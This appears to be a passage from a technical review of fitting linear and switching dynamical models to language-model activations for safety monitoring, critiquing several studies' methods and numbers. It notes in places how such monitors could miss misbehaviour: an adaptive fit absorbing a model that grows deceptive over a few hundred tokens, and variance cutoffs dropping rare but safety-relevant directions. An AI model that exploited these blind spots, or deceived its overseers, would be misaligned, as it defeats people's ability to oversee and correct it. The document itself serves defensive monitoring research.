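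Barenholtz's other finding is more encouraging for a monitor. The extrapolation error has a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the word, and the figure is nearly the same for two Pythia models. So on ordinary stories the error doesn't mainly flag improbable words, which is an obvious worry with prediction errors. It may depend more on the kind of word, since even a fully predictable "the" can have activations far from those of the noun before it. The error does contain some information about the text, because people read words with a higher extrapolation error slightly more slowly, even after accounting for surprisal and word frequency.

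## What happens when the dynamics change within a text?

Published measurements suggest that activations follow different rules at the beginning and end of a text, whereas fitting a single matrix assumes one rule throughout. One can instead refit the matrix as the text proceeds, or fit several matrices in advance and switch between them according to a hidden variable. Two studies have tried the second approach on language models, using one vector per sentence, and both report better predictions than with a single matrix. The size of the improvement depends on details of the evaluation that neither study settles.

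### Stationarity

A sequence is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. For a linear model, this means that the average vector doesn't depend on position, and that the covariance between two vectors depends only on how many tokens apart they are. Statistics can change while the rule stays fixed, as with a swing that slows to a stop. But if the rule itself changes, a single least-squares fit gives a weighted average of the old and new rules. Suppose a number follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$ in the first half of a text and $x_{t+1} = 0.3x_t + w_t$ in the second, with equally strong noise. One fit to both halves gives a factor of about 0.80. This is closer to 0.9 because the first half fluctuates more, and it makes the squared error in the second half 27% larger than it would be with a factor of 0.3.

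Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, tested whether activations are stationary in two language models reading a large mixed collection of texts. The number of dimensions that the activations occupy grew steadily with position in the text. The correlation between activation vectors a fixed distance apart also depended on position. An artificial stationary sequence, made for comparison, showed almost none of either effect. A matrix fitted to the first 200 tokens of many texts could therefore describe the activations at token 2,000 poorly.

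They also report that up to 80% of a vector's variance lies in the space spanned by the 500 vectors before it. The projection's weights are computed using the vector itself, so this figure doesn't show how well the earlier vectors predict it. A trained module that rebuilt each vector from earlier ones explained only 29% to 40% of the variance, and it too used the current vector to select which earlier ones to draw on.

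Some changes are gradual, such as the growth of the context, while others happen at boundaries in the text. In 50 synthetic stories, Lubana and colleagues found that the slowly changing part of the activations was much more similar within an event than between events. In chats, the same part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. Activations also reflect changes of topic. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (Leckie, 2026) studied models listing things such as animals, which they do in clusters (sea animals, then another group). Certain directions in the residual stream became active during and shortly before a switch between clusters, and pushing the activations along them changed how often the models switched.

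The move from reasoning to answering can also be abrupt. According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a model that writes out its reasoning stays uncertain for a while and then suddenly becomes confident, after which further reasoning adds little. There is reason to expect the rule governing the activations to change at such points, and not just their statistics, because attention couples positions in a way that depends on the current vectors, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes.

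### Holding still, then jumping

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how quickly activations lose their resemblance to earlier ones. They centred and scaled the vectors at each layer, then computed the average dot product between vectors $\tau$ tokens apart. In five models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, the resemblance faded slowly, and more slowly in deeper layers. A linear system with a few modes produces a sum of exponential decays, but hierarchically structured text tends to produce power laws, which eventually fade more slowly than any exponential. A linear system therefore needs many modes with widely spread half-lives to approximate them.

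Part of the resemblance never fades, because each text has its own average vector. This can badly distort a fit that pools many texts. Suppose half the variance of a number comes from a constant that differs between texts, and half from independent noise at each token. The pooled fit gives a factor of 0.5 and a half-life of one token, even though the constant lasts for the whole text and the noise is gone by the next token. Cagnetta and Acevedo isolated the constant part by shuffling the tokens' positions within each text, and removed it by subtracting the text's mean. A live monitor would have only a running estimate of that mean.

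They also trained a small transformer on artificial 32-token sentences, each generated from a tree of hidden variables in which higher variables govern longer stretches of tokens. The resemblance between activations dropped in steps, at the distances where these stretches end. The network seems to hold a variable's value until its stretch is over and then replace it. In the language models, a sparse autoencoder was used to split activations into more readable directions, called features. Individual features stayed active for longer runs in deeper layers. Removing one long-lasting feature lowered the resemblance within its run by 3% to 13%, compared with at most 0.7% for a feature that was active only briefly.

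A single matrix can't represent the difference between a value that decays gradually and one that stays constant and then jumps. Take a topic variable with variance 1 that keeps its value from one token to the next 98% of the time and otherwise takes a fresh random value. The best linear rule multiplies it by 0.98, which implies a half-life of 34 tokens. The value actually stays constant for 50 tokens on average and then jumps, so no text would show this decay. The rule's errors are tiny except at the jumps, which make up 2% of the tokens but account for 99% of the squared error. The errors are uncorrelated over time, so the rule also passes the whiteness test. A monitor that watches for large prediction errors would mostly detect changes of topic.

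### Refitting as the text goes along

The simplest adaptive method is a sliding window, which refits the matrix to the last $N$ pairs of vectors. A forgetting factor does much the same thing more smoothly. It chooses the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{s<t} \mu^{\,t-1-s}\,\|x_{s+1} - A x_s\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ is slightly below 1, so that old pairs count for less. The effective memory is about $1/(1-\mu)$ tokens, or 100 for $\mu = 0.99$. A recursive formula updates the matrix at each token without solving the whole regression again.

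A short memory reacts quickly but gives a noisy matrix. If the vectors have $r$ dimensions and the $N$ pairs were independent draws from a bell curve, the noise in the estimated matrix would increase the squared error on new data by a fraction of $r/(N-r-1)$. Keeping the increase to 10% takes about 110 pairs in 10 dimensions, 440 in 40, and 1,400 in 128. Many passages on a single topic are shorter than that. Shrinking the matrix towards one fitted on a large corpus would reduce the noise, at the cost of adapting less. (A limited search found no published test of windows or forgetting factors on a transformer's activations.)

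*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) shows the same difficulty on a small scale. Transformers were trained to predict sequences of 40 states, in which one linear system generated the states before a change point and an unrelated one generated the rest. Every version's error jumped at the change. Even after detecting the change, the predictor had to learn a new matrix from a handful of steps.

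Another drawback of adaptive fits is that they can miss gradual deception. If a model becomes deceptive over a few hundred tokens, an adaptive matrix adapts to the deceptive passage, and its prediction errors there are no longer unusually large. The monitor therefore needs a fixed reference for normal text, even if it also keeps an adaptive fit.

Change-point detection is more conservative. It keeps the old rule until the evidence for a new one is strong. A standard version accumulates the score

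$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{old}}(x_t \mid x_{t-1})}\right)$$

and reports a change when the score passes a threshold. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* applies this family of methods to the moment when a reasoning model becomes confident. With activations, the obvious problem is that $p_{\text{new}}$ is unknown. It has to come either from the few vectors since the suspected change or from a library of rules fitted beforehand, and a switching model is such a library.

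### Switching between a few linear rules

A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) has $K$ linear rules and a hidden regime $s_t$ that says which one applies. Slightly simplified from Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, the model is

$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}, \qquad x_{t+1} = A_{s_{t+1}}x_t + b_{s_{t+1}} + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t.$$

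Each regime has its own matrix, offset and noise level. The regime is hidden and usually lasts for several steps, whereas in the input-switched network described earlier, the visible token determines the matrix at every step. The matrices are learned from a large corpus, so after a change the monitor only has to recognise a known regime, which takes far less data than learning a new matrix. However, it has no parameters for a regime that was missing from the corpus.

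Researchers applied switching dynamical systems to text before anyone applied them to a transformer's activations. In *Generating Narrative Text in a Switching Dynamical System*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2020) gave each sentence of a five-sentence story a hidden vector, and the sentence's sentiment determined which matrix updated that vector. They objected to using a single matrix because it allows only one way to move through a story.

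If the vectors $x_t$ are themselves observed, one can estimate the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the regimes and refitting the rules:

1. Start from a rough guess, for example by clustering the vectors.
2. For each step of each text, compute the probability of every regime given the current rules. A forward pass combines the evidence up to that step, and a backward pass adds the evidence from later steps.
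3. Refit each regime's matrix and offset by least squares, with each step weighted by the probability that it belongs to the regime. Re-estimate $T_{ij}$ as the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$ divided by the expected time spent in $i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a poor solution, so the starting guess matters. The user must also choose $K$. A common choice minimises the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly the model fits and adds a penalty for every extra parameter. (Whether the true regimes are recoverable at all is a question for the next section.)

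If $x_t$ can only be observed with measurement noise, exact estimation is infeasible, because the distribution of $x_t$ depends on the entire history of regimes, and four regimes over 100 steps have about $10^{60}$ possible histories. Linderman and colleagues therefore use random sampling. Both studies of language models avoid the problem by treating the projected activations as the state. Linderman and colleagues call this special case an autoregressive hidden Markov model. Like DMD, it has no separate term for measurement noise.

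In the standard model, the chance of switching depends only on the current regime. Linderman and colleagues tested this model on a simulated car that follows an oval track. It learned the straights and the bends but switched between them at random times, so the laps it generated looked nothing like those in the data. Their recurrent version lets the switching probabilities depend on $x_t$, so the car turns when it reaches the bend. Leckie found that some activations rise before a change of topic, which suggests that the recurrent version is needed for language models too, but neither of the studies below uses it.

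### Four regimes in written reasoning

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final layer's vector at each sentence boundary while eight open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, reasoned through benchmark questions in writing. This gave about 9,800 traces and 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. A single matrix, applied to each vector, explained 51% of the variance of the next one. The remaining errors formed several clusters, which suggested that the steps followed more than one rule.

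They then kept the 40 directions in which the vectors varied most, which hold about half the variance, and used EM to fit four regimes. In regime $s$, the model predicts

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_s V^{\top} h_t + b_s\right),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the 40 directions. On held-out traces, $R^2$ rose to 0.68. They also removed parts of the model one at a time:

| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
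| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| One matrix, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, offsets only ($M_s = 0$) | 0.35 |

Carson and Reisizadeh report 0.74 for the full model in the table but 0.68 in the text, and don't explain the difference. Either way, the increase from 0.51 overstates the benefit of switching, because some of it comes from the projection. The fair comparison is with one regime in the same 40 dimensions, over which the extra regimes add between 0.10 and 0.16.

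Carson and Reisizadeh don't report a persistence baseline, but the model in the last row is close to one. With $M_s = 0$, it copies the current vector and adds one of four constants. Plain copying would presumably score no better than this model's 0.35, so the fitted matrices seem to predict better than copying does.

But that comparison is less reliable than it looks, because Carson and Reisizadeh discarded every step shorter than a cutoff to remove "jitter", and copying predicts short steps well. A live monitor couldn't apply this filter in advance, since measuring a step's length requires the next vector. The filter might also have helped create the clusters that motivated the regimes, because removing the middle of a bell curve leaves two separate humps.

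The traces also average only about four steps each (40,000 steps in 9,800 traces), which is very little for learning how long a regime lasts.

The most serious doubt is whether the regime estimates use future data. Carson and Reisizadeh's prediction formula weights the regimes by their probabilities given the vectors so far. But they say they compute these probabilities with the forward-backward algorithm, and their appendix defines them using the whole trace. In that case, the regime estimate for a step would depend on where the step went, which can inflate $R^2$. For example, if numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve, earlier numbers don't help predict the next one, yet picking the closest of four well-placed constants *after* seeing each number explains 88% of the variance. The effect would be much weaker in 40 dimensions, but even a small effect could account for a gain of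 0.10.

The fitted rules carry over to new tasks better than to new models. A switching model fitted to one model's traces on one benchmark scored 0.60 to 0.66 on the same model's traces from other benchmarks, and 0.28 to 0.48 on traces from models in other families. The scores of 0.69 to 0.74 on the original model and benchmark seem to come from the same traces used for fitting. A developer would probably have to refit the monitor for each new model.

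### An induced false belief

Carson and Reisizadeh's second experiment is closer to safety monitoring. They ran Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT through about 3,000 conversations of roughly 50 sentences each, on twelve themes such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. Some conversations were neutral, and others contained misleading prompts at set points. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score, $P(\text{True})/(P(\text{True})+P(\text{False}))$. Most conversations ended with a score near 0 or 1.

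The switching model has three regimes, described as factual, transitional and misinformed, and a small neural network trained to convert the state into a belief score. In 88% of conversations for Llama and 85% for Gemma, the switching model correctly predicted whether the language model would end up believing the claim. Simulated conversations also reproduced the timing of the shifts.

The text and the table report different results for the baselines. In the table, a single linear model reaches 55% and 52%, and a small recurrent network reaches 68% and 65%, but the text gives a range of 62% to 78% for the baselines. For $R^2$, the linear model scores about 0.45 in the text but 0.35 and 0.33 in the table, and the recurrent network scores 0.57 to 0.58 in the text but 0.48 and 0.46 in the table. The switching model outperforms the baselines under either set of numbers, though by quite different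 margins.

Carson and Reisizadeh also don't state how many of the 50 sentences the switching model is given before it predicts the final belief. The 88% figure would be an impressive early warning after ten sentences, but after 49 it would mostly reflect the current state, which a probe could measure. And since the misleading prompts caused the false beliefs, a classifier that only recognised those prompts might have done well too, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

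### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used switching models to compare four pairs of language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model and a counterpart further trained in step-by-step reasoning. They recorded the vector at the last token of each sentence while the models worked through four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics problems.

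They used CEBRA, an encoder that neuroscientists developed for brain recordings, instead of a linear projection. It is trained to make the encodings of neighbouring sentences similar and those of distant sentences, or sentences from different problems, dissimilar. They then fitted the regimes by EM and chose the number of regimes by BIC.

The title promises persistent states, but the averages across benchmarks are mixed. Persistence here is the share of steps on which the regime stays the same. Harrasse and colleagues find a more consistent rise in what they call transition structure, which is the distance between the switching probabilities and a uniform choice among the regimes. The last column is a calculation from the first two:

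| Pair (base → reasoning) | Persistence | Effective number of regimes | Distance from uniform | Persistence minus 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.6 → 5.3 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.0 → 5.8 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen/QwQ 32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.3 → 5.6 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

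Persistence rises clearly for Llama, slightly for the 32-billion pair, and hardly or not at all for the other two. The last two columns are nearly identical because the distance from uniform equals the persistence minus $1/K$ when staying in the same regime is the only move more likely than chance. The consistent rise in this distance therefore adds almost no information beyond the first two columns. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, the rise comes entirely from a larger number of regimes. That increase might simply reflect longer texts, since reasoning models usually write more and BIC tends to allow more regimes when there is more data.

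The evidence for persistence is better when Harrasse and colleagues fix the number of regimes at five. Persistence then rises in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four benchmarks. It also rises on school mathematics problems that both models solved, so correct answers alone don't explain the increase. For the 14-billion-parameter pair, the average run in one regime grew from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences. But persistence fell when the researchers themselves trained Llama 8B on reasoning traces.

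### What the controls rule out

CEBRA's training objective makes neighbouring sentences look alike, which could create persistence by itself. Harrasse and colleagues therefore retrained the encoder on random pairs of sentences from the same trace. The reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12 combinations.

On two benchmarks, the switching model explained 4 to 12 percentage points more variance than a single linear rule when the sentences in each trace were in their real order, but 5 to 44 points less when they were shuffled. Harrasse and colleagues also infer each regime from the whole trace, including later sentences. The shuffled result is some evidence that this doesn't explain the switching model's gain, since access to later sentences should have helped on shuffled traces as well.

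Two details of these results fit less well with the idea that reasoning training creates regimes. The gain from switching was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six comparisons. At middle layers, the switching model also explained only 24% to 48% of the variance for reasoning models, compared with 45% to 65% for base models, so reasoning models, which most need monitoring, seem harder to predict.

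In the state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted matrices but assigned them to the wrong regimes. Predictions got worse everywhere, and more so in later layers. This shows that the matrices differ from one another, but matrices fitted to arbitrary clusters would also perform worse after a swap, so the test doesn't show that the regimes exist in the language model.

The regimes correspond to the roles that sentences play in the text. A language model labelled each sentence by its role, such as setting up the problem or checking a result. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

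### Steering and pruning

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to transplant a reasoning model's dynamics into its base model. Every 20 tokens, they found the regime closest to the base model's current activation, looked up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model, and pushed the activation in the direction that this next regime's rule implied. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, the base models solved 22% to 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

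The comparison figure of zero is misleading because Harrasse and colleagues chose problems that the model had already failed. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight attempts. They don't report results for fresh attempts without the push, or for attempts with a random push of the same size. The most likely next regime is usually the current one, so it isn't obvious that the intervention transfers much of a reasoning strategy.

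Their other application, PrefixGuard, is more like a monitor. It generates four partial answers up to a quarter of the token budget and scores each one, with a penalty for time spent in regimes associated with wrong answers in earlier data. It completes only the best partial answer, generates further attempts, and chooses a final answer by score. The baseline, self-consistency, samples several answers and takes the most common.

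PrefixGuard did better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Each combination has only 18 to 50 problems, again ones that the base model had failed. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100%, comes from 21 problems, and the baseline's standard deviation there was 21.7 points. The consistency across combinations is more convincing than any single result. If the two methods were equally good and the combinations independent, the chance of 11 or more wins would be only 0.3%. It is unclear whether the regimes caused the improvement, because the baseline, self-consistency, doesn't use activations, and the comparison lacks a plain classifier trained on the same partial answers.

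### From sentences to tokens

Both studies model steps between sentences because steps between tokens were too noisy. Carson and Reisizadeh found that the changes from one token to the next are far smaller than those between sentences and mostly reflect syntax. Neither study discusses another advantage of sentence ends, which is that the last token is nearly always a punctuation mark, so recording only there holds the token almost constant. A token-level model also has to account for differences between kinds of token, such as nouns and commas, at every step. If it has four regimes, they might well correspond to four kinds of token instead of phases of reasoning. Including the token as an input would help, as would first extracting the slowly changing part of the activations, which Lubana and colleagues do.

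The sentence-level results suggest that, for tokens, a switching model is more promising than refitting over a window. A persistence of 0.8 means a regime lasts five sentences on average, or about 125 tokens if a sentence has 25. A window would need about 440 tokens to estimate a matrix in 40 dimensions reasonably well, so an average regime would end long before the window filled. A switching model only has to identify the new regime. At 125 tokens per regime, the prior odds against a switch at any given token are 124 to 1. If each new token multiplies the odds of the new regime by 1.65, the odds become even after about ten tokens.

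Ten tokens is well within a sentence, so a token-level monitor could give a warning before the sentence is complete, which a sentence-level monitor can't do. Code or a command to an outside program may have no sentences at all. But the estimate of ten tokens assumes that the regimes are as distinct at the token level as at the sentence level, which nobody has measured. A live monitor also has to infer the regime from the forward pass alone. When Harrasse and colleagues needed regimes during generation, they couldn't use the backward pass, so they used the nearest cluster centre instead. They don't report how often this agreed with the regimes inferred from the whole trace.

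## How far do the data determine the fitted model?

A switching model with four regimes in 40 dimensions has 6,400 matrix entries, and two fits that predict equally well can differ in many of them. A model is *identifiable* if different parameter values always imply different distributions of data, so that unlimited data would determine the values. Most models are identifiable only up to some ambiguity, which may be harmless, such as the order of the regimes. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* that when the ambiguity isn't harmless, equally good fits can represent contradictory dynamics. Limited data cause further errors, even in an identifiable model.

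### A hidden state has no fixed coordinates

Subspace identification recovers a hidden state $x_t$ only up to a change of coordinates. Replace $x_t$ with $Tx_t$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix, and the matrices

$$A' = TAT^{-1}, \qquad B' = TB, \qquad C' = CT^{-1}, \qquad D' = D$$

give exactly the same predictions as before. Take the rotating system from the section on DMD, with an instrument that records only the first coordinate. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes $A$:

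$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & -0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & -0.02 \\ 2 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices produce the readings 1, 0.9, 0.77, 0.621, so no amount of data could favour one over the other.

Comparing hidden-state matrices entry by entry is therefore meaningless. Both matrices have the eigenvalues $0.9 \pm 0.2i$, because a change of coordinates never alters eigenvalues. It also preserves the products $CA^kB$, which give the effect of an input on the reading $k+1$ steps later, and, up to scale, the pattern $Cv$ that an eigenvector $v$ produces in the recorded activations. Fits should be compared by these eigenvalues, products and patterns. A hidden number that never affects any reading cannot be recovered from the data, whatever the coordinates.

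Plain DMD doesn't have this problem, because the recorded activations fix the coordinates. But the problem returns if one compares matrices from two different language models, or from two fits for which the main directions of the activations were computed separately and used as coordinates.

### More unknowns than transitions

A matrix $A$ that maps one vector of 4,096 numbers to another has 16.8 million entries. A text of 500 tokens gives 499 transitions, each with 4,096 numbers to predict, so there are only about 2 million equations. The data don't determine what $A$ does to any direction $v$ perpendicular to all 499 input vectors $x_t$. For any vector $w$, the matrix $A + wv^{\top}$ makes the same predictions on the data as $A$ does, since $v^{\top}x_t = 0$ at every step. The pseudoinverse solution maps all such directions to zero, but this is a convention and not evidence of what the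 activations would do.

Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* that DMD then returns as many modes as there are transitions. A 500-token text would give 499 modes and a 300-token text would give 299, regardless of what the language model is doing.

Pooling texts provides enough transitions to fit a matrix to ordinary text. By the formula in the section on refitting, about 45,000 independent transitions would keep the extra squared error from estimation to 10% when fitting in all 4,096 dimensions. That is about 90 texts of 500 tokens, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. A shortage of transitions is a more serious problem for a matrix fitted to one text, or to a kind of misbehaviour for which a developer has only a few dozen examples.

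The usual remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. With 40 dimensions, the matrix has 1,600 entries and a single text supplies about 20,000 equations. But the standard method keeps the directions with the most variance, so it can drop a direction that matters for safety but is rarely active. Suppose a direction has the value 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is about 0.1, so a variance cutoff of 1 would drop it, even though its value on that one token is ten times the typical value along a kept direction.

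Someone building a monitor could add known directions of this kind, such as ones a probe has found, to the kept ones by hand. The monitor could also track the length of the discarded part of each vector. This would show when a token has moved the activations in directions the matrix doesn't cover, though it wouldn't predict anything.

### Directions that the text never moves

Even a large number of tokens can't determine the model if they all move the activations in the same few directions. Control engineers call the requirement for enough variation *excitation*. In ordinary regression, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly $\sigma/(s\sqrt{N})$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $s$ is how much the input varies in that direction, and $N$ is the number of transitions. If $s$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, then 10,000 transitions give a standard error of 1. With an error that large,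 we can't reliably tell a coefficient of 0, which makes a pattern fade at once, from a coefficient of 1, which makes it last forever.

Poor excitation can be much worse than this in a system with many dimensions. In *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) simulate a chain of $n$ numbers in which noise and inputs enter only the last one. At each step, each of the other numbers becomes the average of itself and the next number in the chain. The amount of data that least squares needed for a given accuracy seemed to grow exponentially with $n$. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this for some classes of system. If noise or inputs push every direction directly, the amount needed grows only polynomially.

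These results concern recovering $A$, which is harder than predicting well. If ordinary text never moves the activations along some direction, errors in that part of the matrix don't affect predictions on ordinary text. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* similarly notes that when two fitted matrices are used to tell two kinds of text apart, a difference between the matrices matters only along directions in which the text moves the activations. This becomes a danger if unsafe text moves the activations along directions that ordinary text doesn't. A matrix fitted to ordinary text would still give predictions there, but they would depend mostly on the fitting method.

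Engineers usually improve excitation by adding a test signal. For a transformer, the test signal has to be the text itself. Adding a signal to the recorded activations wouldn't help, because changing the vector at one token doesn't directly affect the next vector in the same layer. The remedy is to use more varied text, including text that resembles the behaviour of concern.

### Feedback from sampled tokens

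When a language model reads a fixed document, its activations don't affect the tokens, but when it generates text, each token depends on earlier activations and affects later ones. Control engineers call this a closed loop, and it can make regression results badly misleading. For example, a thermostat turns the heating up on cold days, when the room is also slightly cooler than usual, so someone who regressed room temperature on heating could conclude that heating cools the room. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a general result for one common method. As noise becomes large compared with any outside signal, the estimate approaches the negative inverse of the controller, so it describes the controller rather than the system being controlled.

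In a language model, the counterpart of the weather is context that the fitted model leaves out. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is $y = u + c$, where $u$ is the direct effect of the new token and $c$ is the effect of omitted context, with variance 1. The true coefficient on $u$ is 1. If the language model chooses tokens that suit the context, then $u = c + e$, where $e$ is the randomness of sampling. The regression of $y$ on $u$ gives

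$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(u,c)}{\mathrm{var}(u)} = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{var}(e)}.$$

The estimate is 1.5 if $e$ has variance 1. If a lower sampling temperature reduces the variance to 0.25, the estimate is 1.8. If the model always picks the top token, $e$ is zero and the estimate is 2.

Having the model read fixed text removes the feedback loop from its outputs to its inputs, but not all of the bias, because human authors also choose words to suit the context. Using random tokens would remove the correlation between tokens and context, but the resulting activations may be nothing like those on real text.

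The biased coefficient is the right one for a monitor that only predicts, provided the text it monitors is produced the same way as the text used for fitting. The example suggests fitting a monitor for generated text on text from the same model at the same temperature. A matrix fitted to Wikipedia could have somewhat different coefficients. The bias matters more for interpreting $A$ and $B$ separately.

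Control engineering has several remedies. Dahdah and Forbes (2023), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, adapt one of them, the indirect approach, to Koopman models. They fit the whole loop, from an outside reference signal to the output, then use the known controller to work out the system inside the loop. Their controller is linear, but a language model's upper layers and sampler are nonlinear. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), the indirect approach is guaranteed to converge to the right answer only for linear systems. Mercère describes newer subspace methods that handle feedback better, on the assumption that the loop contains a delay of at least one step. Text generation has this delay because the model picks each token using activations from the previous position.

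Language models also allow a remedy that most physical systems don't, because the software computes the exact probability of every possible next token. Subtracting the average embedding under those probabilities from the embedding of the sampled token gives $e$ in the example, which is uncorrelated with anything earlier. Regressing $y$ on $e$ alone therefore gives the correct coefficient of 1. This requires random sampling, because $e$ is zero whenever the model is set to always pick the top token.

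### Noise that looks like forgetting

Measurement noise makes DMD's patterns appear to fade too quickly, as in the earlier example where a factor of 0.9 came out as 0.45. Dawson and colleagues derive the size of this bias. If $X$ holds the true vectors and $N$ the noise, then for small noise the average fitted matrix is about

$$A\left(I - \mathbb{E}[NN^*](XX^*)^{-1}\right),$$

so the fit shrinks $A$ most in directions where the noise is large relative to the signal. More data doesn't help, since both $NN^*$ and $XX^*$ grow in proportion to the number of transitions. The random part of the error does shrink. By their estimate, the bias becomes the larger part once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds $\sqrt{n/m}$, for $m$ transitions in $n$ dimensions. With 10,000 transitions in 100 dimensions, that is a ratio of only 0.1.

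Dawson and colleagues propose three corrections. The first estimates the noise variance and reverses the shrinkage. The second fits one matrix forwards in time and another backwards, multiplies the forward matrix by the inverse of the backward one, and takes the square root of the product, so that the two biases cancel. The third, total least squares, allows for errors in both the earlier and the later vectors. They tested all three on 1,000 noisy recordings of a two-dimensional oscillation, each with 100 snapshots. Standard DMD was clearly biased, and each correction removed nearly all of the bias.

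Two of these corrections would fail on a process driven by fresh randomness, as activations are by sampled tokens. Suppose a single number follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$, has settled into a steady state, and is measured without noise. The forward fit gives 0.9. The backward fit also gives 0.9, because the covariance of neighbouring values is the same in both directions. Multiplying the forward fit by the inverse of the backward fit, 1.11, and taking the square root gives 1, so the effect of past randomness appears never to fade. Total least squares also gives 1. Reversing the shrinkage works if the measurement noise variance is known, and subspace identification works even if it isn't.

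Software records activations almost exactly, so there is hardly any measurement noise. But a part of the vector that depends only on the current token has the same effect as measurement noise on an estimate of a slower pattern, such as the topic. The topic's half-life, calculated from DMD's eigenvalues, can then be far too short. DMD's one-step predictions are still as good as they can be from the present reading alone. In the earlier example, 0.45 is the best factor for making that prediction.

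### Eigenvalues that move too easily

Even a very accurate matrix can have inaccurate eigenvalues. Consider

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0.001 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has the eigenvalue 0.9 twice, which implies a half-life of 6.6 tokens. The second has eigenvalues $0.9 \pm \sqrt{10 \times 0.001}$, or 0.8 and 1.0, so one of its patterns never fades. Changing one entry by 0.001 has moved a system that looked safely stable to the edge of instability. If that entry is $-0.001$ instead, the eigenvalues are $0.9 \pm 0.1i$, and the matrix appears to contain a rotation with a period of 57 tokens.

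These matrices are non-normal. The first has stable eigenvalues, but a disturbance of size 1 in the second state component makes the first component grow to about 39 after nine or ten steps, before both decay. The eigenvalues are sensitive to the small entry because it feeds the amplified first component back into the second.

If independent noise of variance 1 enters both numbers at each step, about 70 transitions are enough to reduce the standard error of the lower-left entry to 0.001, because the first number varies so widely. But the eigenvalues depend on the square root of that entry, so reducing their typical shift to 0.01 takes about 700,000 transitions. For a single number with a factor of 0.9, about 1,900 transitions give the same precision.

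Short forecasts are much less sensitive to the difference between the two matrices. Ten steps after the disturbance, the first number is 38.7 under one matrix and 44.6 under the other. After fifty steps, the values are 2.9 and 50. Reporting the predicted response over the monitor's horizon is therefore safer than drawing conclusions from an eigenvalue near 1. One can also report the pseudospectrum, which is the set of eigenvalues of all matrices within the estimation error of the fitted one.

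We don't know how far matrices fitted across tokens depart from normality. Matrices computed across layers depart from it strongly. On a scale from 0 (a normal matrix) to 1, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the departure fell from 0.91 in early layers of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.47 in late ones. Those matrices describe how a layer responds to a perturbation, so they are only weak evidence of what a regression between tokens would give.

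### What the theorems guarantee for one matrix

For a truly linear system, mathematicians can say how fast the estimate improves. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, study least squares on a single sequence from $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + w_t$, where the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. If all eigenvalues of $A$ are below 1 in size and the sequence is long enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

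$$\|\hat A - A\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(d/\delta)}{T\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma)}}, \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{s=0}^{\infty} A^s (A^s)^{\top}.$$

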